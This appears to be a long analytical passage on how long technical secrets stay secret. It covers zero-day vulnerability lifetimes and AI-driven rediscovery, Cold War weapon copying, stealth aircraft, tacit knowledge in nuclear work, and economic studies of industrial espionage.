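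Police, emergency services and utilities in many countries use TETRA, a European radio standard from the 1990s. Manufacturers received its ciphers only under confidentiality agreements and had to protect them inside the radios. In 2023, three researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue announced that they had extracted the ciphers from a radio. One of them, TEA1, reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits, so an ordinary computer could try all of the about four billion possibilities. The standards body rejected the word "backdoor" and said that export rules had determined the cipher's strength. It later agreed to publish the ciphers.

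The TETRA ciphers were therefore out of public view for close to thirty years, about four times as long as RC4. The locked hardware explains part of this, but the researchers needed only months, so the rest may be that few people with the necessary skills tried. The length of public secrecy also doesn't show who else had the ciphers. Whoever weakened TEA1 knew about the weakness from the start, and an intelligence service that broke into a radio in, say, 2005 would have had good reason to keep quiet.

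### How long undisclosed flaws last

Unlike other technical secrets, software flaws come with data on how long they stay secret. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Some governments and firms collect these flaws to break into other people's systems, but anyone else with the same program can rediscover them.

In 2017 Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, examined one such private collection. It held more than 200 flaws found between 2002 and 2016. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years from its private discovery to public disclosure. According to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017), a quarter did not last 1.51 years, while another quarter lasted more than 9.5. These figures are close to what a constant hazard would produce. With an average life of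 6.9 years, the time by which a share $q$ of flaws have gone would be

$$t_q = -6.9\,\ln(1-q),$$

which gives 2.0 years for the first quarter and 9.6 years for the first three quarters. The real flaws went a little faster at the beginning, but a flaw that had already lasted five years was in about as much danger as a new one.

Independent rediscovery accounted for only part of this. RAND put the chance that an outsider would find a given flaw at 5.7% a year, but a mean lifetime of 6.9 years implies that about 14% of flaws disappear each year, if the rate is constant. Some disappear because programmers rewrite the code for other reasons, without noticing the flaw. The Intercept (2017) reported that neither severe flaws nor those in widely available programs disappeared faster than others. The second finding is surprising, since more people search popular software for flaws.

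The sample is limited because it came from a single group, which presumably preferred flaws it expected to last. RAND could also detect a rediscovery only if the finder made it public, so it would have missed a foreign agency that found the same flaw and kept it secret. Reports differ on how many of the flaws had become public. Federal Times says 40% were still unknown to the public, while Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* says 40% had become public. Both could be right, because RAND classed some flaws as neither clearly alive nor clearly dead. An exploit seller interviewed for Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* thought the findings too optimistic and put the average life nearer to one year, with a maximum of three.

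In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a higher rate using different evidence. They examined records of flaws in software such as the Chrome browser and the Android phone system, and counted how often two people had reported the same flaw. In their revised version, 12.7% of all flaws had more than one finder. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

The rate reported by Herr and colleagues isn't directly comparable with RAND's, though it is about twice as large, because RAND's is the chance of rediscovery per year and theirs is the share of flaws rediscovered. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month. The July version of their paper gives 12.57% for Chrome within sixty days, roughly twelve times RAND's rate over the same period, which is only about 1%.

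Some of that gap comes from who is searching. Browser makers pay for reports, so hundreds of bounty hunters search the same code with similar tools, often right after a new version appears. They tend to find the easiest flaws. The flaws RAND's group kept had probably survived such a search already. A public record also misses fewer collisions, because it shows two reports of the same flaw whether or not either finder publishes. Herr and Ablon warn in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a joint presentation by members of the two teams, that the time interval alone can change the result significantly.

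For a secret that its holder chose because it was obscure, a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year is the better guide. At that rate, the secret has a 56% chance of going ten years without being rediscovered and about a 0.3% chance of going a century.

### Rediscovery with AI

These rates come from a time when people did the searching. By 2026, AI systems could find flaws in real software by themselves, and people using the same systems began to find the same flaws. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system's kernel, complained that duplicate reports had made the kernel's private security list almost unmanageable. "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret," he wrote, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. The list was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years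 before. The project has told finders to treat flaws found with AI as public from the start.

A security official at an open-source foundation, quoted in The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, estimated that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates. That is more than double the overall share that Herr and colleagues found, though it is one person's estimate for one project. *HoF-Bench (2026)* also found frequent rediscovery in an experiment that gave models below the frontier the source files in which another AI system had found real flaws. Across all runs, the models found most of those flaws again, though no single run did. Repeated runs helped, and spreading the runs over different models helped more, because the models missed different flaws. The task was much easier than searching a whole program, because the models were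 given the right files.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that compares a decade of public records, provides the broadest evidence. Newly published vulnerabilities rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The number of people and groups credited with finding one rose 2.6-fold, and 70% of the credits went to first-time finders. Where the age of the code is known, the monthly count of severe flaws surfacing after at least ten years was 6 to 11 times higher between July and October 2026 than in 2025.

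The figure for old flaws allows a rough guess at what may be happening to stockpiles like the one RAND studied. If the yearly risk of rediscovery has risen by the same factor, it has gone from 5.7% to between 30% and 48%, and the average time to rediscovery has fallen from about 17 years to between 1.5 and 3. This assumes that hoarded flaws resemble the ones in the public records. Lbath and colleagues cannot say how much of the rise is due to AI, because most records don't name the tool. Nobody seems to have repeated RAND's study on a private collection since these systems arrived, and the preprint still cites the 2017 rate.

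A case from October 2026 shows how several parties can find the same flaw. Lbath and colleagues report that three parties told the makers of PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, about the same flaw within six weeks. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, adds that one of the two critical flaws PHP fixed that month had first come up in a 2024 audit. The security team had argued over how to fix it and did not know that it allowed attackers to take over a server. An outside review by AI companies raised the alarm in August. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out.

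Attackers have not visibly made much use of the newly discovered flaws so far. The Next Web reported that the security firm VulnCheck could confirm attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI. Lbath and colleagues also found no decrease in the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first known attack. However, these figures cover only disclosed flaws, so they would not include cases where an agency rediscovers a rival's hoarded flaw and uses it quietly.

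Searching for software flaws has also become cheap, and its cost can now be estimated. In October 2026 OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel and found 948 separate flaws, each with a working method for taking full control of a machine. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) puts the cost at $1,279 per flaw. Ten days later, 299 of the flaws were under public discussion, but some of that discussion probably came from OpenAI's own reporting, so the figure cannot be used as a rediscovery rate.

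A sample of the attacks contained ten techniques that outside experts had never seen. OpenAI has withheld the details, and its model isn't public. But Lbath and colleagues estimate that freely downloadable models have recently taken about eight months to match the scores of closed ones on security benchmarks. After a similar delay, anyone who wants the ten techniques may be able to search for them with a downloadable model, without stealing anything from OpenAI.

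## Stealth aircraft, missiles and the skills that documents leave out

Someone who steals a cipher or a software flaw can use it the same day, but a country that captures a foreign bomber has to make every part itself if it wants more. In the early Cold War, the Soviet Union twice copied an American weapon in about two years. Countries that later learned secrets about stealth aircraft took far longer to build anything comparable, and it isn't obvious that secrecy was the reason.

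### Copies of a bomber and a missile

The B-29 Superfortress cost the United States about $3 billion, more than the atomic bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. The Soviet Union asked for 120 and got none. On 29 July 1944, a B-29 damaged in a raid on Manchuria landed at Vladivostok. Three more soon came down on Soviet territory, one in a crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes how the Soviet Union copied them to build the Tu-4.

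In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, kept a second for reference and flew a third. They measured, weighed and photographed every part, identified its material, and assigned the parts to scores of design bureaus and hundreds of factories. Soviet mills could not roll aluminium sheet to American thicknesses, so the engineers had to decide whether each piece could be slightly thicker or thinner. They still kept the weight within one percent of the target. Tupolev rejected his suppliers' own versions of the parts because one change would force others. He had also spent years as a prisoner on an absurd charge, and he feared that Beria might treat a change as treason.

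The copy first flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. When three copies appeared at a Moscow air show that August, Western observers hoped they were the captured originals, but a fourth aircraft, a passenger version, ruled that out.

Boeing had taken about 25 months from the order for its first B-29 prototypes to their first flight, so the copyists saved little time between order and first flight. But the first Tu-4 came off a production line, while Boeing flew its prototype before many of the B-29's systems existed. The Soviet Union was also well prepared, having led the world in large bombers in the 1930s and made engines for years under licence from Wright, the American firm that supplied the B-29's. Tupolev used a Soviet engine instead of copying the American one, though according to FAS his engineers added the B-29's turbocompressor and heat-resistant bearings to it.

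The Sidewinder, an American missile that steers towards the heat of an aircraft's engine, was easier to copy. Taiwanese pilots first fired it in combat in September 1958. The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait* recounts that at least one missile hit a Chinese MiG-17 without exploding, and the pilot flew home with it. Chinese engineers removed the missile and sent it to the Soviet Union, where it became the model for the K-13. The K-13 entered service in 1960, according to the EurAsian Times, which also quotes a Soviet engineer, Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, comparing the Sidewinder to a university course in building missiles.

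A small team of US Navy engineers had made the Sidewinder as simple as they could. They put the heat-seeking device in the missile instead of relying on bulky equipment in the aircraft, so a single missile gave the copyists nearly the whole system. The K-13 copy had serious shortcomings, much like the early Sidewinder, which worked only from behind a target in a clear sky.

In both cases the copyists had a complete specimen and an industry not far behind the one that had made it. But the weapons they copied were already ageing. In 1951 the Soviet Union's new bomber force consisted largely of copies of the American B-29. By then, Soviet-built MiG-15 jets were shooting down so many B-29s over Korea that the Americans stopped sending them by day.

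### A public theory and a secret aircraft

A stealth aircraft reflects so little radar that defenders notice it late or not at all. A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echo. The waves spread out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. If $\sigma$ is the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how much it reflects, then the distance $R$ at which a given radar can detect it follows

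$$R \propto \sigma^{1/4}.$$

To cut an aircraft's detection distance to a tenth, designers must cut its radar reflection to a ten-thousandth, and at that level tiny faults matter. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret design office, the Skunk Works, recalled that a test aircraft once showed up brightly on radar because three screws were not quite tight.

Designers can tilt flat surfaces so that they reflect radar away from its source, but the edges still scatter some of it in other directions. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist in Moscow, worked out how to calculate this scattering and published his method as a book in 1962. Soviet officials apparently saw no military use in it. The US Air Force translated the book in 1971, and a few years later a Lockheed mathematician, Denys Overholser, used the method in a computer program that predicted the reflections from a shape made of flat panels. Lockheed's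 first stealth test aircraft, Have Blue, first flew in December 1977. Its successor, the F-117, first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983.

In August 1980, after leaks to the press, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States could build aircraft that radar had great difficulty detecting. The Air Force did not acknowledge the F-117 itself until November 1988, when it released one blurred photograph. It had kept the aircraft at a remote base in Nevada and flown it only at night. In 1986 a toy company sold a model of the rumoured aircraft with smooth curves, but the real one consisted of flat facets, so outsiders who knew that a stealth aircraft existed still guessed its shape wrong.

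On 27 March 1999 a Serbian missile unit shot down an F-117 near Belgrade, and local people and officials collected the pieces. The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter* repeats the claim that China may have benefited from the wreckage.

| Layer | How outsiders got it | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to calculate reflections from edges | Ufimtsev's book | 1962 | None: public before Lockheed used it |
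| That a stealth aircraft works | Brown's announcement | August 1980 | Under three years from Have Blue |
| The shape of the F-117 | Air Force photograph | November 1988 | Seven years from its first flight |
| Its materials | Wreckage in Serbia | March 1999 | Nearly 18 years from its first flight |
| Making stealth fighters in quantity | China's own work, with some stolen help | J-20 in service, 2017 | 12 years after the American F-22, 34 after the F-117 |

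The last layer stayed secret much longer than the others, but it is harder to say what protected it. From 1988 any rival could know the theory, the shape and the fact that the aircraft worked, yet the first Russian and Chinese stealth fighters did not fly until 2010 and 2011. The Air Force kept its coatings, computer programs and test results secret all that time, and a rival that had them would surely have built a stealth fighter sooner.

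Yet the Soviet Union never put a stealth aircraft into service, even though it had Ufimtsev and, from 1980, official American confirmation. Ufimtsev later said that Soviet designers had shown no interest in his theory. They also had weaker computers, and after 1991 Russia had very little money. China in the 1990s was still learning to build ordinary modern fighters. Cost and difficulty probably caused most of the delay after 1988, and the Air Force's secrets probably added some years.

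### What China stole, and when

In August 2010 a jury in Hawaii convicted Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2 stealth bomber, of selling secrets to China. He had helped Chinese engineers design an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder to detect. A judge sentenced him to 32 years in prison. In 2009 the press reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35, the newest American stealth fighter. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, admitted helping hackers steal files on American military aircraft.

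The J-20 made its first flight in January 2011. James Anderson, a former senior Pentagon official quoted in The National Interest, says that espionage significantly advanced the aircraft and saved China time and resources. Gowadia's work concerned a missile, and files copied around 2009 came too late to determine the J-20's design, because engineers settle the main shape of a fighter years before it flies. The files could still have helped with the aircraft's electronics or its later versions.

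Stolen F-35 data could have mattered more for China's second stealth fighter, the J-35, whose forerunner flew in 2012. The J-35 looks a lot like the F-35. Aircraft built for similar jobs often look alike because the same physics applies, but The National Interest's *Stolen Secrets* rejects that as the whole explanation and attributes the Chinese designs to a mix of theft and ordinary domestic research. No Chinese records have emerged to show how much each contributed, so any estimate of the years espionage saved is even less certain than for the Soviet atomic bomb.

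### Complexity as a barrier

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that theft might not help much because weapons have become so much more complex, and therefore much harder to copy. Many scholars had assumed that a latecomer has the advantage, since it can copy what works and skip the failures. Gilli and Gilli think this was true around 1900. In 1905 the Japanese navy sailed mostly British-built warships, and by 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

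They count hundreds of components in a combat aircraft of the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 on 1.7 million and the F-35 on 5.6 million. In a jet engine, an error of a tenth of a millimetre can cause trouble. Every component can interfere with others, and the number of possible pairs rises from about 125,000 among 500 components to 45 billion among 300,000. In most pairs the two components never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do.

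Gilli and Gilli conclude that an imitator now needs an industry almost as advanced as the innovator's before it can use a stolen design at all. It also needs the experience of people who have already solved thousands of small conflicts between parts. Both are hard to get, and much of the experience is held by whole organisations and isn't written down.

Their main evidence is two cases. Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a new kind of battleship, in 1906 and tried to keep the details secret, but Germany had a comparable ship in service by 1909. The F-22 entered service in 2005, and China was still struggling to match it when they wrote, despite having the internet, a global market in components and one of the largest hacking programmes in the world.

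Tupolev's bomber fits this argument better than it first appears. Boeing's engineers had already made the parts work together, so Tupolev avoided conflicts between them by changing almost nothing. He could do this only because he had whole aircraft to measure. China never had an F-22 to take apart. A thief with only some of the files must fill the gaps with his own parts, and those parts may not work with the rest.

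The political scientist Robert Farley raised several objections in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). One was that the Dreadnought was mostly a new arrangement of existing guns, turbines and armour, all of which Germany could make, while the F-22 needed new technologies. A fair comparison would need an equally novel weapon from 1906 or an equally simple one from today. Gilli and Gilli devoted the first part of a three-part reply to this point, The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019).

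Farley also thought they had neglected the legal arms trade, which may spread skill better than hacking does. When a country buys a production licence, the seller's engineers come and show the buyer's workers what to do. China assembled Russian Su-27 fighters under licence from the late 1990s and then built its own version without a licence. The Soviet aircraft industry had likewise learned engine-making from Wright long before it saw a B-29.

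Farley thinks missiles spread more easily than aircraft. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2014 testimony, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, also treats missiles as an exception. It describes Chinese applied research as too weak to develop modern weapons in most other fields, although Chinese factories could by then manufacture them. Sixty-one years after the unexploded Sidewinder, the US Air Force was developing a new long-range air-to-air missile, partly in response to China's PL-15.

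As a civilian example, Gilli and Gilli say that Google and Microsoft struggled to cope with Apple's smartphone technology. Microsoft did fail, but most of the world's smartphones were running Google's Android system when the article came out. Google had built something that did the same job as the iPhone without copying it part by part, and a rival usually needs only an equivalent product.

China's aircraft have also improved a great deal since 2019. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) cited the Pentagon's view that China was at or near the frontier in many technologies, though it still listed the difficulty of copying as a limit. By late 2025 outside estimates put China's J-20 fleet at around 300, compared with about 185 American F-22s. By then the J-35 had taken off by catapult from China's newest aircraft carrier, and two new tailless designs had been flying in public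 view since December 2024.

Engines took China longest. It began work on the WS-10 in the 1980s but was still buying Russian engines for its best fighters, including the first J-20s, well into the 2010s. J-20s with a version of the WS-10 appeared around 2020. By 2025 photographs seemed to show some with the WS-15, the more powerful engine the designers had wanted from the start. China does not publish how long these engines run between overhauls, which was a weakness of the older ones. Outsiders also cannot measure how visible the J-20 is to radar, so it may still be inferior to the F-22.

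Gilli and Gilli seem to have been right that complexity lengthens the delay. Germany needed about three years to answer the Dreadnought, while China needed about two decades after the F-22 entered service to get a stealth fighter with the engine intended for it. But they were too confident that the gap would stay open. They wrote in The Washington Post that those who feared China would steal its way to the front "needn't be quite so worried". China has since closed most of the gap, though not mainly by stealing.

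### What a visitor learns from a working laser

Gilli and Gilli rely on the older idea of tacit knowledge, or practised skill, which the chemist Michael Polanyi introduced in Britain in the mid-twentieth century. He summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". He had a political purpose, arguing that governments could not plan science if much of it was personal skill.

Riding a bicycle is the standard example of a skill that nobody learns from written instructions. The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar when he followed the British laboratories that tried to build a powerful new gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. None succeeded from published articles alone. Every group that got a laser working had been in contact with people who already had one. Talking to someone who had only studied the subject did not help, and some groups failed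 even with good contacts.

Part of the reason was discretion, as some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more. In other cases nobody knew what needed saying. For example, one wire in the laser had to be short, but the early builders did not realise this. People who had seen a working laser copied its layout and so got the wire right without thinking. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they sit, so someone who worked only from the diagram could easily make the wire too long.

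Dennis describes the same thing with cyclotrons, early machines for smashing atoms. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers about them, yet other laboratories often could not build one without hiring one of his students. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists in America, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work.

In 1952 the United States founded Livermore as its second nuclear weapons laboratory. Its designers had access to everything that Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests, in 1953, failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing.

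The failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Livermore designers were deliberately trying new ideas and materials. Los Alamos staff might also have failed with those. If the newcomers had copied a proven design from the documents, they might well have succeeded the first time. They had working devices by 1955, so whatever skill they lacked delayed them by less than three years.

Dennis reports that American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the United States had only about fifty such designers at the height of the Cold War. He thinks a lack of such people would slow a determined state but not stop it. He calls it a "show slower" because a programme without experienced people fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer.

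### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, extended this idea to question the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They agreed that textbook knowledge will survive anything short of social catastrophe, but argued that skill exists only in people and is lost if they have no successors. If designing a weapon depends on such skill, and everyone stopped designing weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, later designers could not simply copy the old weapons. They would have to repeat much of the original process of invention.

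*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), which reprints the article, sets out three kinds of evidence. The first is that the founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated their task. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones might solve the theoretical problems. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy once the material was available. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Within three years the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

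MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. Designers told them that computer programs of up to a million lines could not replace human judgment, and that it took a full-scale test to show whose judgment was good. Finally, the two sociologists looked at countries that had tried to copy an existing bomb. The Soviet Union had stolen plans and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain took longer still and ended with a different design.

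Each kind of evidence has a weakness. Los Alamos grew partly because officials decided to purify plutonium there, and its staff, unlike any later team, could not be sure that a bomb would work. The designers gave their interviews when a test ban threatened their work, so they had a reason to stress that nobody could replace them. The Soviets spent most of their four years finding uranium and building reactors, so the length of their project is weak evidence about design skill. The three Livermore physicists who later produced a credible design from public sources had no weapons experience, but they never had to build it.

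MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded three points. A newcomer can learn from earlier programmes roughly how hard the job is. Much of the necessary skill also exists outside weapons laboratories, in civilian nuclear power and non-nuclear military work. And a group willing to accept a crude weapon might find a simpler route. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, added that South Africa had to some extent taken such short cuts.

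Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, based a reply on something like the second concession. He argued that the skill behind nuclear weapons was always spread across many kinds of workers, such as machinists, chemists and explosives workers, rather than confined to a small group of designers. These workers keep adapting their skill to new tools and new jobs. If the weapons laboratories closed, he argued, some of them would do related work elsewhere, and their skill would change without disappearing. Anyone reviving the weapons later would have to bring the different trades back together and retrain them, but would not have to start from nothing.

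If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a ban becomes easier to maintain with each decade, because fewer people know how to break it. If Sims is right, this effect is limited as long as related trades survive, as they would for most technologies.

### Fogbank

An American material code-named Fogbank offers a partial test. It is used in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and the government has never said publicly what it is. A plant at Oak Ridge made it from 1975 until 1989, and the government later demolished the building. In 2000 officials decided to refurbish the W76 and found that they would need more Fogbank. Few records of the process survived, and almost everyone who had made the material had retired or left.

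Officials considered a substitute but chose to make Fogbank again, partly because they had done it before. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the nuclear weapons agency had spent $69 million on the production problems, which had delayed the refurbished warheads by at least a year.

Los Alamos published an explanation the same year. Even when engineers followed the old process as closely as they could, the material came out wrong. They eventually found that a modern cleaning step was removing an essential impurity that one of the ingredients had always contained in the original process. The original workers had relied on this impurity for fourteen years without knowing it.

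This case supports MacKenzie and Spinardi, in one respect more strongly than they might have expected. They imagined skills being lost over a gap of two generations, but here eleven years was enough. The people in charge also had plenty of money, permission to read every surviving document, and old warheads with the material still inside. A foreign spy would have had none of these, except perhaps some of the documents. The work did resemble reinvention, because copying the recorded steps failed.

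But even the original workers could not have told the engineers about the impurity, so the missing piece was not really a skill that had been lost with them. Some might still have brought back habits that happened to preserve it. Chemists found the answer with modern instruments, roughly as Sims would predict, and came to understand the material better than its first makers had. Losing the old process added about a year to a refurbishment that took about eight years to produce its first warhead.

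Plutonium cores for warheads are a similar case over a longer period. The United States stopped making them in quantity in 1989, when it halted production at its Colorado factory. Los Alamos made about thirty between 2007 and 2011, stopped again, and completed the first of a new series in October 2024. The effort has faced delays and rising costs. Much of the difficulty comes from old buildings and dangerous work, along with lost skill, but nobody at Los Alamos doubted that the laboratory could eventually make the cores.

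In both cases the laboratories stayed open, younger physicists went on learning from older ones, and no one was deliberately trying to get rid of the knowledge. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, which would also require dismantling its supply of materials and its institutions, and changing what people think the weapons are for. Much more knowledge might be lost under those conditions than was lost with Fogbank, but no nuclear power has tried this on that scale. South Africa, the only country to build nuclear weapons and give them all up, had only six.

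### Skill that becomes equipment

Some skills disappear because a machine makes them unnecessary. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method for copying DNA. When it was new, a laboratory often depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Then manufacturers standardised the steps and built them into a machine. A laboratory can now buy one and train someone to run it, even if that person never learned from anyone who knew the inventor. Similarly, laboratories that wanted a particle accelerator once had to hire Lawrence's students, but now even a factory can order one.

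To design a stealth aircraft in 1975, Lockheed needed a mathematician who had read an obscure Russian book. Today an engineer can buy software that calculates how a curved shape reflects radar. The software replaces one of the skills that used to protect the secret, but a manufacturer still needs the coatings and workers who can fit panels closely enough.

This and Gilli and Gilli's claim that copying gets harder with time can both be true, because they concern different targets. The newest fighter or the most advanced chip keeps getting more complex, so a rival who wants to match it has more to learn each decade. But a fixed level of performance gets easier to reach as better tools and better-trained people become available everywhere. The second trend matters more for an indefinite ban on AI above a set level of capability.

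In 1945 Stalin needed hundreds of factories and the threat of prison to match the B-29. Brazil, which had hardly any aircraft industry then, now uses imported engines to build a military transport that is much faster than the B-29 and carries more than twice its bomb load.

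## Industrial processes: how fast rivals obtain them

Most technical secrets concern things simpler than a stealth fighter, such as the temperature of a coating or the order of steps on a production line. Firms hold thousands of these secrets, so economists have been able to estimate how fast rivals learn them.

### What rivals know after a year

For an article published in 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how quickly their rivals learned about new technology. On average, rivals knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how the finished product or process worked within about a year. The second period starts later, because a project has no detailed workings to leak until it is well advanced. Major projects often took three years or more, so rivals had a good chance of hearing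 about one before it was half finished.

Processes leaked somewhat more slowly than products. A rival can buy a product and take it apart, but a firm can develop a process with little outside help and keep it hidden inside its factory, as Bessemer did. According to Mansfield, engineers changed jobs, talked to friends at other firms and went to conferences. Suppliers and customers passed on what they had seen, and rivals read patents. Few of the channels he described involved spying. Some firms made little effort to hide anything because they thought they would fail.

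Mansfield's figures are the firms' own estimates of what their rivals knew, which can easily be wrong. They are also averages, which a few secrets lasting for decades would hardly change. Even a rival who knows how a product works may be unable to make it. In a 1981 study of 48 new products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitators typically spent about 65 percent as much as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long.

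Later researchers used citations instead of asking firms. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports that the most common lag before one firm's science appears in another's is 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. These lags are much longer than Mansfield's, partly because a citation appears only after the second firm has done and written up its own research. Because papers and patents are public, the lags have little to do with secrecy and are closer to Quist's baseline, the time information takes to reach a rival when nobody hides it.

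Managers value secrecy even though a secret may leak after twelve months and openly available information can take years to spread anyway. In a survey of nearly 1,500 American industrial laboratories, published in 2000, Wesley Cohen and colleagues found that managers considered secrecy effective for about half of their innovations, and patents for fewer. Many firms need only enough time to sell the first version and start on the next.

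### What the Stasi's informants were worth

East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Ministry for State Security (Stasi), logged the scientific and technical material it received from informants in the West. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, and Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate what the stolen information was worth.

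The Stasi's database lists 189,725 items supplied by 2,968 informants from 1968 to 1989. The median informant delivered four items, and the most productive, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344. Evaluators had tagged every item with keywords, which Glitz and Meyersson used to match about 150,000 items to sixteen branches of industry. Two-thirds of those items concerned computers and electronics.

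They then compared the flow of information with productivity. If a branch produces output $Y$ from capital $K$ and labour $L$, its total factor productivity is the multiplier $A$ in

$$Y = A \times F(K, L),$$

so a branch with a higher $A$ gets more from the same machines and workers. For each branch they asked whether the gap between West and East shrank faster after a larger inflow of stolen information:

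$$\text{change in } \ln\left(\frac{A_{\text{West}}}{A_{\text{East}}}\right) = \beta \times \text{past inflow} + \text{other factors}.$$

A negative $\beta$ means spying helped the East. The other factors included the size of the original gap, and patent applications as a stand-in for each country's own research. An inflow one standard deviation above average went with a 6.9-point reduction in the gap.

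Glitz and Meyersson checked whether the Stasi had spied most in branches that were about to improve anyway. They repeated the calculation using only informants who were already active at the start of the period. They also examined cases where informants suddenly stopped delivering, assuming that these departures had nothing to do with a branch's prospects. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the original calculation. The stolen information did not predict changes in the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, as one would expect if only East Germany was using it.

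Glitz and Meyersson (2020), published in the *American Economic Review*, estimate that without espionage, East German productivity as a share of the West German level would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. A share of 40 percent, for example, would have been about 35 percent. The working paper gave a much smaller estimate. It put the average productivity gap at 189 percent in 1989 and estimated that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage, which is equivalent to a share roughly 2 or 3 percent lower. Both versions estimate a benefit, but its size evidently depends a good deal on the method.

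West German industry was still far more productive in 1989, after two decades in which espionage had brought the East thousands of items of information a year. Most of these items probably made little difference, since Glitz and Meyersson found that a small number of high-quality ones produced most of the gain. They also found that espionage helped most in branches already close to the West German level. Electronics received the most information but was very far behind. Its productivity gap was 416 percent, and the working paper estimates that it would have been 562 percent without espionage.

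Stolen information also partly replaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more of it tended to apply for fewer patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis considered the whole programme a failure for this reason, and because the secrecy around stolen material clashed with the openness research needs. Glitz and Meyersson accept that the espionage displaced research but think it raised productivity overall. Two other factors also contributed to the gap with the West. Western export controls kept advanced manufacturing equipment out of the East, and the planned economy gave factory managers little incentive to use new methods well.

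Delay added to these problems in the case of the one-megabit memory chip. In November 1986 the head of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the chip. Informants delivered manufacturing information in May 1988, a sample in June and the technology of the chip itself in September. That month Zeiss presented its own first samples to Erich Honecker, the East German leader. Japanese firms had been selling such chips since about 1986, and East Germany never managed to mass-produce them.

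### Eleven thousand inventions under secrecy orders

The American government sent secrecy orders to Davida and the Seattle inventors in 1978 under a system that had once been far larger. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could forbid an inventor to disclose anything in a patent application. Four agencies reviewed the applications being considered for secrecy, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough for an order. The inventor could not appeal, and from 1941 disclosure could bring two years in prison and a fine of $10,000.

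*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) reports that the office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, covering roughly one in 25 applications. At the peak, it sealed more than half of the applications in the most sensitive fields, such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945, it lifted nearly all the orders at once. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy.

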